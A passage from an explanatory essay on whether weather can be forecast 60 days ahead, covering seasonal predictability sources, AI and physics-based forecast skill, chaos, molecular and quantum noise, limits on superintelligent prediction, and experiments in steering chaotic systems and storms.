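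The odds show the same contrast. Suppose that the ocean shifts the expected average of a season upwards by half a standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. With a normal distribution, the warmest third begins 0.43 standard deviations above the old average, which is now 0.07 below the new one. The chance of a season in the warmest third therefore rises from 33 to about 53 per cent:

$$P = 1 - \Phi(0.43 - 0.50) = \Phi(0.07) \approx 0.53$$

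Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a season in the coolest third falls to about 18 per cent, so a warm season is three times as likely as a cool one. In the town, half a standard deviation of the seasonal average is about 0.76 °C. The same shift is only 0.15 standard deviations of the daily temperature, so the chance that a single day falls in the warmest third of daily temperatures rises only from 33 to 39 per cent.

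### El Niño and La Niña

El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific that returns every few years and usually lasts most of a year. La Niña is its cool counterpart. In normal years, the trade winds push warm surface water westwards towards Indonesia, where it feeds heavy rain. During El Niño, the winds weaken, the warm water spreads east and the rain follows it. Heat from the rain clouds then disturbs the flow of air over much of the globe and can shift storm paths in the middle latitudes.

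In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) tested whether an AI weather model had learned this response. GenCast advances in 12-hour steps and has no ocean model. They started it on 1 November, held that day's sea-surface temperature anomalies constant, and ran it to the end of February. It reproduced much of the observed rainfall pattern for the strong La Niña of 2010–11 and the strong El Niño of 2015–16. Indonesia and southern Africa tend to be wet during La Niña and dry during El Niño, while the opposite is true along the US–Mexico border.

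This source of skill clearly extends to day 60, and it is unusually strong at the end of 2026. In August, the *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026) from NOAA's Climate Prediction Center gave a more than 90 per cent chance of a very strong El Niño in the autumn and winter. Such years can improve forecasts far from the Pacific. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) reports higher skill in predicting the North Atlantic Oscillation in moderate and strong El Niño or La Niña years than in weak or neutral ones. This oscillation is a variation in the air pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores, and it influences whether European winters are mild or cold.

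### Sources that fade sooner

The Madden–Julian oscillation is a pattern of heavier and lighter rainfall that moves east through the tropics and typically recurs every 30 to 60 days. A forecaster who knows where the wet phase is today can estimate where it will be in a few weeks, and so where tropical cyclones are more likely to form. The oscillation also affects weather outside the tropics. *The role of the oceans for subseasonal prediction* (2026) found that letting the model's ocean respond to the air above it improved forecasts of the oscillation after the first week.

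*Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated limit of five to seven weeks for predicting the oscillation, which is short of two months. It also cites a range of 20 to 45 days for current physics-based models, depending on the season and the phase. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of ECMWF's AI model built to forecast up to six weeks ahead. Its forecasts of the part of the oscillation that reflects rain clouds kept a correlation above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for ECMWF's physics-based model. Schloer and colleagues warn that their five test years contained few independent episodes.

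The stratosphere, which begins about 10 km above the ground, provides another signal in winter. Strong westerly winds normally circle the Arctic there, but about every other winter, large waves rising from below disrupt these winds so much that they reverse and the air warms sharply. The effects can spread downward over the following weeks. In Schloer and colleagues' simulations, northern Europe was on average colder and drier than normal 10 to 35 days after such a warming, while southern Europe was warmer and wetter. Only about half of the simulated warmings had a strong effect at the surface.

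Predicting the warming itself is harder. In forecasts started on 13 January 2009, half the AI model's ensemble members predicted the warming that occurred later that month, but none of the physics-based ensemble's members did. A warming under way today would have lost most of its usual influence by day 60, and forecasters cannot yet know about one that will begin in five weeks.

Soil moisture lasts longer, for weeks to months according to *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026). Much of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water when the ground is wet, but more of it heats the air when the ground is dry, so a dry spring raises the odds of hot days in summer. Snow also affects air temperature, because it reflects sunlight and uses up heat as it melts, but a thaw or a fresh storm can change the snow cover within days.

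### Long-term warming

Global warming shifts the odds in almost every season, because forecasters usually compare a season with a fixed period in the past. ACCAP's *December 2025 Climate Outlook Briefing* (2025), for example, describes outlooks for Alaska that give the chances of three categories relative to 1991–2020. In a town that warms by 0.3 °C per decade, 2026 is about 0.6 °C warmer than the middle of that period. Given the example town's seasonal spread, this warming alone raises the chance of a season in the warmest third to about 49 per cent.

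Such a forecast has skill against the old baseline, but it contains no information about this year in particular, so an almanac adjusted for the trend would do as well. The Climate Prediction Center found that the warming trend in the oceans was the main driver of the temperatures that a group of North American models predicted outside the tropics. A fair test of the other sources of skill must therefore remove the trend first.

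### Measured skill in weeks 3 and 4

The best recent evidence comes from the AI Weather Quest, a public competition that ECMWF started in August 2025. Each week, teams submit forecasts for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each point on a global grid, they give the probability that the week's temperature, pressure and rainfall will fall into each of five ranges that are equally likely under climatology. Teams submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so they cannot tune them to what happened.

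If $F_k$ is the forecast chance that the outcome falls in one of the lowest $k$ ranges, and $O_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, the penalty for one forecast is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k - O_k)^2, \qquad \text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{RPS of the forecasts}}{\text{RPS of climatology}}$$

The skill score, RPSS, is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is no better than climatology and negative for one that is worse. When the score is small and the forecast probabilities are well calibrated, it is about 0.57 times the square of the correlation between the predicted shift and the outcome. A score of 0.06 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32.

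ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) includes these scores for the winter of 2025/26:

| Forecast | ECMWF's physics-based model, week 3 | The same, week 4 | LPM, week 3 | LPM, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over land | 0.062 | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.057 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Rain over land | 0.013 | −0.005 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

LPM, an entry by Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, blends ECMWF's probabilities with a recalibrated version of them. This simple correction raised the skill of the rain forecasts from almost none to a correlation of about 0.3.

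Most entries did worse than climatology, and only seven of the 18 teams that qualified for an overall ranking that winter scored above zero. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Weather Quest* that purely data-driven models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based model only for rain. The leading entry, MicroDuet, used machine learning to correct the physics-based forecasts and beat them for all three variables in both weeks.

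*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction behind MicroDuet. One part learns how a model's probabilities have been wrong at each place and time of year. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. ECMWF's uncorrected temperature and pressure forecasts for 2016 to 2024 were worse than climatology in weeks 3 and 4 because small faults in the model had accumulated. ECMWF's standard correction raised their scores to between 0.06 and 0.11, and the new method improved these by 16 to 37 per cent. At best, the result corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5 for a weekly average.

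More models have since beaten climatology, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes most of the increase to new entrants rather than to improvement in established models. It also reports that skill was particularly high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves outside the tropics. Results from a single year may therefore overstate the skill forecasters can expect in a year with fewer such events.

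Skill also depends on the region. In de Burgh-Day and colleagues' evaluation of 38 years of forecasts, most of the temperature skill in week 3 was in the tropics and over the oceans. The two AI models they tested, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, did less well there than a physics-based model that simulates the ocean. Schloer and colleagues found a similar weakness in their AI model, which also doesn't simulate the ocean. In the competition, it beat ECMWF's physics-based model over parts of Europe and Asia but did worse over the tropical Pacific.

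AI models use much less energy per forecast, about 1/200 as much in this case, so centres can run larger ensembles. Larger ensembles help when the predictable signal is weak. With the example town's slow part, the mean of 51 members would have a correlation of 0.165 with a single day's temperature, and the mean of 200 members would have a correlation of 0.189, but adding more members could never raise it above 0.2.

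### The second month and the season

*AI reconstruction of European weather from the Euro-Atlantic regimes* (2025) evaluated monthly forecasts of temperature and rain in Europe, made with ECMWF's seasonal model, SEAS5, and with a combination of SEAS5 and an AI model. The winter forecasts started on 1 November, so December was their second month and day 60 fell on 31 December. For December, January and February, the forecasts were often only about as accurate as climatology, or less accurate. The same was true of summer forecasts started on 1 May. Even forecasts of monthly averages therefore often offered little improvement on climatology for the European month containing day 60.

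Antonio and colleagues measured skill for the whole season from December to February, with forecasts from 2004 to 2024 and the warming trend removed:

| Correlation with the observed seasonal average | SEAS5 | GenCast, ocean anomalies held fixed | GenCast, given the actual ocean temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Temperature, northern extratropics | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
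| Temperature, southern extratropics | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Pressure, tropics | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Pressure, northern extratropics | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Pressure, southern extratropics | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The last column shows what a perfect forecast of sea-surface temperature would add. The temperature scores improve greatly, but they include air directly above the sea, which takes on the temperature of the water. Pressure is a better guide to where storms go, and its correlation in the northern extratropics does not improve at all. In this model, at least, the ocean affects the northern winter too weakly for a better ocean forecast to help much.

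Forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation had a correlation with observations of 0.25 for SEAS5 and 0.37 for GenCast with fixed anomalies. The comparison covered only about 20 winters, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Both models also predicted smaller swings than actually occurred. Physics-based models that can forecast the oscillation have the same fault, so the real atmosphere may be somewhat more predictable on this time scale than their forecasts imply.

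The Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* gives its temperature outlook for May to July 2026 a Heidke score of 50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With three equally likely categories, the favoured category was therefore right at about two thirds of the places. The score leaves out places where the outlook favoured no category, covers a single season and was helped by the warming trend, so it is weak evidence of how good such outlooks usually are.

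### What a 60-day daily forecast can contain

Some commercial weather sites show a temperature and a weather symbol for each of the next 60 days or more. Such a forecast can justifiably include the average for the date, an adjustment for recent warming and a small shift for the state of the ocean and land. If the average for the date in the example town is 20 °C and the slow part is known to be 1 °C above normal, the best forecast for day 60 is 21 °C, with a 90 per cent range from 13 to 29 °C. The chance that the day will be warmer than average is 58 per cent.

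Even this estimate is optimistic for most of Europe and North America. In the northern extratropics, SEAS5 has a correlation of 0.28 for the seasonal average. With that correlation, the predictable part of the temperature in the example town would be only about 0.4 °C. The correlation for a single day would be below 0.1, and the typical error would fall from 5.00 to 4.98 °C.

The tropics are a partial exception, because daily temperatures there vary less and El Niño has a stronger influence. If the slowly varying part of the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the daily temperature has one of 1.5 °C, the correlation for a single day is 0.67. It is then quite possible to forecast day 60 more accurately than climatology, but not to forecast how that day will differ from the days around it.

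A site that shows 26 °C and sun for a Tuesday two months away, and 17 °C and rain for the Wednesday, is adding detail that no known method can predict. The detail might come from a single model run or a past year's weather, and it makes the forecast worse. In the example town, a run that got the slow part right but had ups and downs unrelated to the real ones would have a typical error of 6.9 °C, compared with 4.9 °C for the smooth forecast.

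Independent checks of these products are scarce. ForecastWatch has collected more than 2.5 billion forecasts since 2003, but its in-depth analyses covered only days 1 to 14 until it began adding seasonal outlooks in December 2025. Its *Fall 2025 Seasonal Outlook Accuracy Analysis* (2025) evaluates maps for a whole autumn, not forecasts for individual days.

Anyone can test this by saving a site's 60-day forecasts for a few years. The test should subtract each month's average, and the normal temperature change within the month, from both the forecasts and the observed temperatures. This removes nearly all the skill that comes from the season, the trend and the ocean. If the remaining ups and downs in the forecasts still matched the observed ones more often than expected by chance, the site would have forecast day-to-day changes two months ahead, contrary to the claim that nobody can.

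## Whether perfect instruments, unlimited computing or greater intelligence would remove the limit

Today's forecasters have imperfect instruments, imperfect models and limited computers. A forecast for day 60 is impossible in principle only if it would still be impossible with the best instruments, models and computers that the laws of physics allow.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the state of everything in the universe at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For this being, now called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". *Demons and Butterflies* (Anthes, 2012) traces a similar idea to Gottfried Leibniz in the 17th century.

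If the world is deterministic, the demon could forecast day 60 despite chaos and any finite-time limit, because it has no initial error that could grow. The question is how many of the demon's powers a physical observer could have.

### The demon's apprentices

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) describes a demon that can compute anything arbitrarily fast, knows the exact laws and can observe the exact initial state. It also describes two hypothetical apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the exact laws but has only noisy observations. The Freshman has noisy observations and a slightly wrong model.

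The Senior Apprentice can't say exactly what will happen, but she can run forward every state her observations allow and work out reliable odds. The ideal forecaster described by Smith, who co-wrote the paper, is in the same position. If weather forecast errors saturate within weeks, her odds for a particular day two months ahead would be practically the same as climatology.

The Freshman does worse. In the paper's example, he predicts the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction $r$ of the most it can hold, with the rule

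$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

where each step is a week. The true law has a small extra term that changes the result of one step by at most 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 possible starting values. The two sets of odds agreed fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped. The Freshman was giving very low odds to what would actually happen. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect and consider it a worse problem than the butterfly effect, because an ensemble can represent uncertainty about the initial state but not an unknown fault in the model.

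That seems too pessimistic for weather forecasts. Forecasters can correct their odds by comparing them with thousands of past outcomes, as the entrants in the AI Weather Quest did for weeks 3 and 4. But the example shows that unlimited computing power is of little use with a wrong model. Greater intelligence might find a better model and so turn the Freshman into the Senior Apprentice. She would still lack the demon's third power, exact observation, which is the one physics restricts.

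### Noise from molecules

The wind is the average motion of many molecules, and in a small enough parcel of air this average fluctuates at random. At room temperature, a parcel half a millimetre across jitters at about 5 micrometres per second. This motion is real, so a better anemometer would not remove it. To predict it, an observer would have to track individual molecules, and the atmosphere has about $10^{44}$ of them. A computer memory that used just one silicon atom per molecule would weigh about as much as the atmosphere.

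Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, studied whether such tiny motions can affect large eddies. They used values typical of the atmospheric boundary layer, the turbulent air nearest the ground, with a largest eddy size of 1 km. Its Reynolds number is about 230 million, while the best simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach about 500. They therefore used a much simpler system, the Sabra shell model, which describes all the motion at each scale with a single complex number $u_n$. Each scale is half the size of the one before:

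$$\frac{du_n}{dt} = B_n(u) - \nu k_n^2 u_n + f_n + \text{thermal noise}$$

$B_n$ is the exchange of energy with neighbouring scales, $\nu$ is the viscosity, $k_n$ is the wavenumber, and $f_n$ is a force that keeps the largest scales moving. Bandak and colleagues started many runs from exactly the same state, so they differed only in their random molecular kicks.

Without the noise, the runs were identical. With it, they separated at the smallest scales first. The variance between runs initially grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk, and then exponentially. After that, the disagreement spread to larger and larger eddies, as Lorenz had described in 1969. For scales above about 10 cm, the time until the motion at scale $\ell$ became random was

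$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is not an error but the rate at which the turbulence turns its energy into heat, per kilogram of air. The boundary-layer value is 0.04 m²/s³, so $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ is 2.92 in the same units, and the time is 9.9 seconds for an eddy of 1 m. The other times follow from the power of two thirds:

| Size of the eddies | Time until molecular noise makes them unpredictable |
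|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 seconds |
| 1 m | 10 seconds |
| 10 m | 46 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes |

The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. It affects only a short first stage, in which the noise grows until it is as strong as the smallest eddies. Bandak and colleagues estimate the length of this stage as roughly

$$t_1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\varepsilon}}\;\ln\frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta}}$$

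where $\theta$ is the energy of the noise relative to that of the smallest eddies, about $3\times10^{-8}$. The square root of $\nu/\varepsilon$ is 0.019 seconds, so the stage lasts about 0.17 seconds. If the molecular motion were a million times weaker, it would last about 0.27 seconds longer. For an eddy 1 km across, this would extend a 17-minute horizon by about a quarter of a second.

The result agrees well with the sum of turnover times, which is 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddy. The total in the shell model is 3.4 turnover times, so each step up in scale takes about 1.3 turnovers. The dimensional argument did not determine this constant, but it is about 1.3 at least in this model.

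Bandak and colleagues call this spontaneous stochasticity. Unlike in an ordinary chaotic system, the outcome stays random even as the noise approaches zero, provided the Reynolds number rises fast enough at the same time. Two different kinds of noise also produced the same odds for the various outcomes. A forecaster could therefore predict those odds, but not which outcome would occur.

### From a kilometre to a weather map

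A shell model does not represent locations, so it contains no storms or fronts. Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether their result holds for real turbulence. The result also concerns three-dimensional turbulence with a spectral slope of −5/3. For a weather system 1,000 km across, the formula would give a forecast horizon of 28 hours. Forecasters predict such systems a week ahead, so the formula does not apply at that scale.

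In Judt's weather simulations, temperature errors of about 0.01 °C reached the large-scale weather within about two days and grew to their maximum size by day 17. Turbulent eddies a kilometre across can easily involve temperature differences larger than 0.01 °C. If molecular noise makes these eddies unpredictable within 17 minutes, it could produce errors as large as those Judt started with in well under an hour. A forecaster who knew everything about today's air except the motion of individual molecules would then still face a limit of two to three weeks. This estimate combines results from a shell model and a weather model with a 4 km grid, and nobody has simulated the whole process from molecular noise to large-scale weather.

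This argument depends on errors growing rapidly at small scales. Molecular noise also moves large volumes of air directly, but only very slightly. A block of air 1,000 km wide and 10 km deep jitters at less than $10^{-18}$ metres per second. This motion would have to double about 63 times to reach 10 metres per second. That would take five months if errors of every size doubled every 2.4 days, or three months if they doubled every 1.5 days. Molecular noise would still limit forecasts, but the limit would be longer than 60 days. Premise 5, that no one can remove all error, therefore rules out a two-month forecast only if small errors grow much faster than large ones. Premise 4 depends on the same fast growth.

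### What quantum uncertainty adds

In classical physics, every molecule follows a definite path, and thermal noise seems random only because we don't know those paths. Laplace's demon would know them. Quantum mechanics rules out such complete knowledge, because no measurement can determine both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly.

Quantum uncertainty quickly makes the paths of air molecules unpredictable. A nitrogen molecule near the ground travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. Even with the best compromise between an accurate position and an accurate momentum, its position is uncertain by about 0.4 nanometres, roughly its own diameter, when it reaches the next molecule. Its direction after the collision depends strongly on exactly where the two molecules touched, so the collision multiplies the uncertainty several hundredfold. Within a billionth of a second, it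 is impossible to predict from any initial measurement which molecule it will hit next.

This means that even an observer who tracked all $10^{44}$ molecules in the atmosphere would not have an exact initial condition. It does not make the weather noticeably less predictable, because thermal noise already makes the smallest eddies random and the strength of the noise hardly matters.

Physicists disagree about whether quantum events are truly random. In the many-worlds interpretation, the equations are deterministic and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe. AI Impacts points out that this doesn't help a forecaster, who would still need to know which branch to expect to end up in. According to Frigg and colleagues, if the world is random, even Laplace's demon could do no better than give the correct probabilities. For day 60, these would presumably be close to climatology too.

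### Pinball and the ceiling on intelligence

In an AI Impacts essay on superintelligence, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use chaos to answer the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent AI system could do practically anything. They define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability but being bound by the laws of physics. They argue that there is a low limit on how well any intelligence can do some tasks, such as predicting a chaotic system.

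Their worked example is a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L = 5$ cm from the others. Suppose that the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance $db$. It then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface has turned by an angle $d\theta$, and

$$db = R\cos\theta\, d\theta$$

Because the ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, its new direction is off by $2\,d\theta$. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least

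$$db' = 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; 5\,db$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk in the centre might miss it. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

A player who could aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for just over three bounces. Improving the aim a millionfold, to within the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces. The uncertainty principle prevents any significant further gain, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain.

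AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with two other games. Humans already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so nothing could do much better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, and greater intelligence would not change this.

The ceiling on prediction is harder to calculate for the weather than for pinball, although the essay treats them as examples of the same limit. In pinball, one rate of error growth and an initial error the size of an atom are enough to calculate it. In the atmosphere, the same calculation with the growth rate of large-scale errors gives three to five months. A ceiling below 60 days depends on the faster growth of small-scale errors, which meteorologists know mainly from models. The essay says that chaos theory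 can establish such ceilings rigorously, which is fair for the idealised pinball table, but nobody has proved one for the weather.

### How much a ceiling matters

Readers who discussed the AI Impacts essay on the forum LessWrong mostly accepted that chaos limits prediction, but they disputed what follows from this. One reader replied that the essay confuses the claim that a superintelligence would be omniscient with the claim that it would be far more capable than humans. The reader argued that an AI that could do the work of trillions of clever and conscientious people would have an enormous advantage without being omniscient.

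This seems right, because being unable to forecast the weather on day 60 is no handicap in chess or engineering, and a rival could not forecast it either. AI Impacts itself accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations, and that humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The weather is good evidence that some tasks have a limit that greater intelligence cannot remove, but we can infer little from it about how many important tasks have one.

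Present forecasts also reach only about ten days ahead, well short of the ceiling of two to three weeks. Anthes points to storms that were successfully forecast long before they formed, and further ahead than a storm's lifetime, which people often assume is the limit.

Greater intelligence could close some of this gap by building better models, extracting more from existing observations or deciding where new instruments would help most. It could probably also make the seasonal odds for day 60 more accurate, but it still could not predict how the weather two months ahead would differ from one day to the next.

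Another reply is that an intelligent agent does not have to predict what it can control. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players do not calculate long series of bounces. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. One reader of the essay went further and called chaotic systems "steerable systems", arguing that if small causes have large effects, someone who understands the system should be able to steer it with very little force.

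### Steering the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann had this hope before Lorenz discovered chaos in his model. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), he listed weather modification among the aims in his funding application for the first computer forecasts, which ran on ENIAC in 1950. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled a talk from around that time in which von Neumann said people would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), von Neumann still expected large-scale intervention in weather and climate within decades.

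Early attempts to change the weather relied more on force than on calculation. On 16 September 1961, an American aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the clouds around the eye of Hurricane Esther to change how the water in them froze. A second aircraft measured weaker winds afterwards. The US government followed this with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981 but never established that seeding weakens hurricanes.

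In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using chaos to control the global weather through a series of small, precisely calculated disturbances. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tried this on a small scale in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, with the kind of data assimilation that ECMWF uses for its analysis. They looked for the smallest change to the starting state that would send a simulated storm where they wanted it, rather than matching the model to observations. Time magazine reported that Hoffman used small changes in wind and temperature to shift the storm's course in a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii in 1992.

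Such experiments made the task too easy. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that earlier studies generally compared a simulated storm with a modified copy of the same simulation. The uncontrolled run served as the truth, even over periods too long to forecast. The researchers therefore knew exactly what the storm would have done without intervention, which nobody trying to control a real storm could know.

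### Experiments with a blindfolded controller

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a fairer test. One run of a model plays the part of nature, and the controller sees it only through noisy observations. They used Lorenz's three equations from 1963. On a graph, the fluid's two directions of turning form the two wings of a butterfly. The aim was to keep the system on one wing. The controller repeated the following cycle every eight time steps:

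1. Combine the new observations with the previous forecast to estimate the current state.
2. Run three forecasts from slightly different versions of that estimate.
3. If any of them switches to the other wing, compare it with a forecast that does not switch, and use the difference to choose a small nudge.
4. Apply the nudge to nature at each of the next seven steps, then observe again.

Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs of 8,000 steps for each combination of settings. Control worked well when the forecasts covered about 300 steps, or four turns around a wing, and the nudges were larger than about 0.04. A nudge of that size is 3 per cent of the typical observation error and an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the state. In a successful run, the system stayed on one wing for more than 100 turns, although each forecast covered only about four.

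Random nudges did not work, and neither did those based on forecasts of less than two and a half turns, about as long as a switch takes to develop. Many individual nudges did not change what happened next, but leaving those out made control much less successful, so their effects must have built up over time.

A later paper, *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), calculated the nudges differently and kept the same system under control with smaller ones. Longer forecasts reduced the required size further. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger test system, even with incomplete observations.

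Sawada and colleagues were apparently the first to try such an experiment in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a 5 km grid. The controller observed the storm every hour, made 100 one-hour forecasts and selected where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hPa within 72 hours. The controller succeeded with five of six settings and failed when the interventions covered the smallest areas. Removing water vapour about 250 km from the centre was most useful, as the drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye.

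Some of the successful interventions covered less than 1,000 km² at a time, whereas an earlier study of cooling the sea surface had concluded that about 100,000 km² would be necessary. But the interventions removed a lot of water, about 0.5 grams per kilogram of air, which is 50 times the assumed error of a humidity measurement. Over a full 1,000 km², in a layer 500 m deep, that is about 300,000 tonnes. Sawada and colleagues say their results do not show that the method is feasible. They also gave the controller extremely good observations and the same model that generated the storm, which eliminated the Freshman's problem and most of the Senior Apprentice's.

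Japan's Moonshot programme, which funded this work, aims to find ways of reducing heavy rainfall by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searches for suitable disturbances with AI weather models, because physics-based models need too much computing for rapid, large-scale experiments. But AI models that don't reproduce the fast growth of small errors may also mispredict the effect of a small disturbance.

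### Why steering is not a forecast

Steering the daily weather of a whole region for two months would be much harder than weakening one storm for three days. A controller would have to correct the existing errors in its estimate of the large-scale weather and the new ones that small eddies keep adding. With the values that roughly reproduced Zhang and colleagues' experiment, these new errors amount to about 0.2 °C after one day in the example town. Changing the temperature of all the air over an area 1,000 km by 1,000 km by 0.2 °C would take about $2\times10^{18}$ joules, slightly more than the world's energy consumption in a day.

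A clever controller would intervene in small, sensitive places, such as a developing thunderstorm, and let the atmosphere supply the energy. But the small features that take the least energy to change also become unpredictable within hours. Their effects on the larger weather would soon become unpredictable too, so the controller would have to measure the weather again and correct the result. No one has shown whether this could work for ordinary weather over a continent.

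Controlling the weather would depend on information that does not exist at the start. In Miyoshi and Sun's runs, the controller observed the system 1,000 times, and after each observation it either nudged the system or left it alone. No one could have listed the nudges in advance, because each one depended on the previous observations. One reader of the AI Impacts essay made the same point about steerable systems, replying that a chaotic system stops doing what one wants when one loses contact with it. AI Impacts also says that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily as uncertainties grew.

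Suppose a future weather-control agency promised a dry day in London 60 days ahead and kept its promise. When it made the promise, it would not have known how the weather would develop or which interventions would be needed. It would have had to keep intervening as the weather changed. If it stopped after a month, errors would have time to saturate in the remaining month, and its promise would be no more reliable than a forecast based on climatology.
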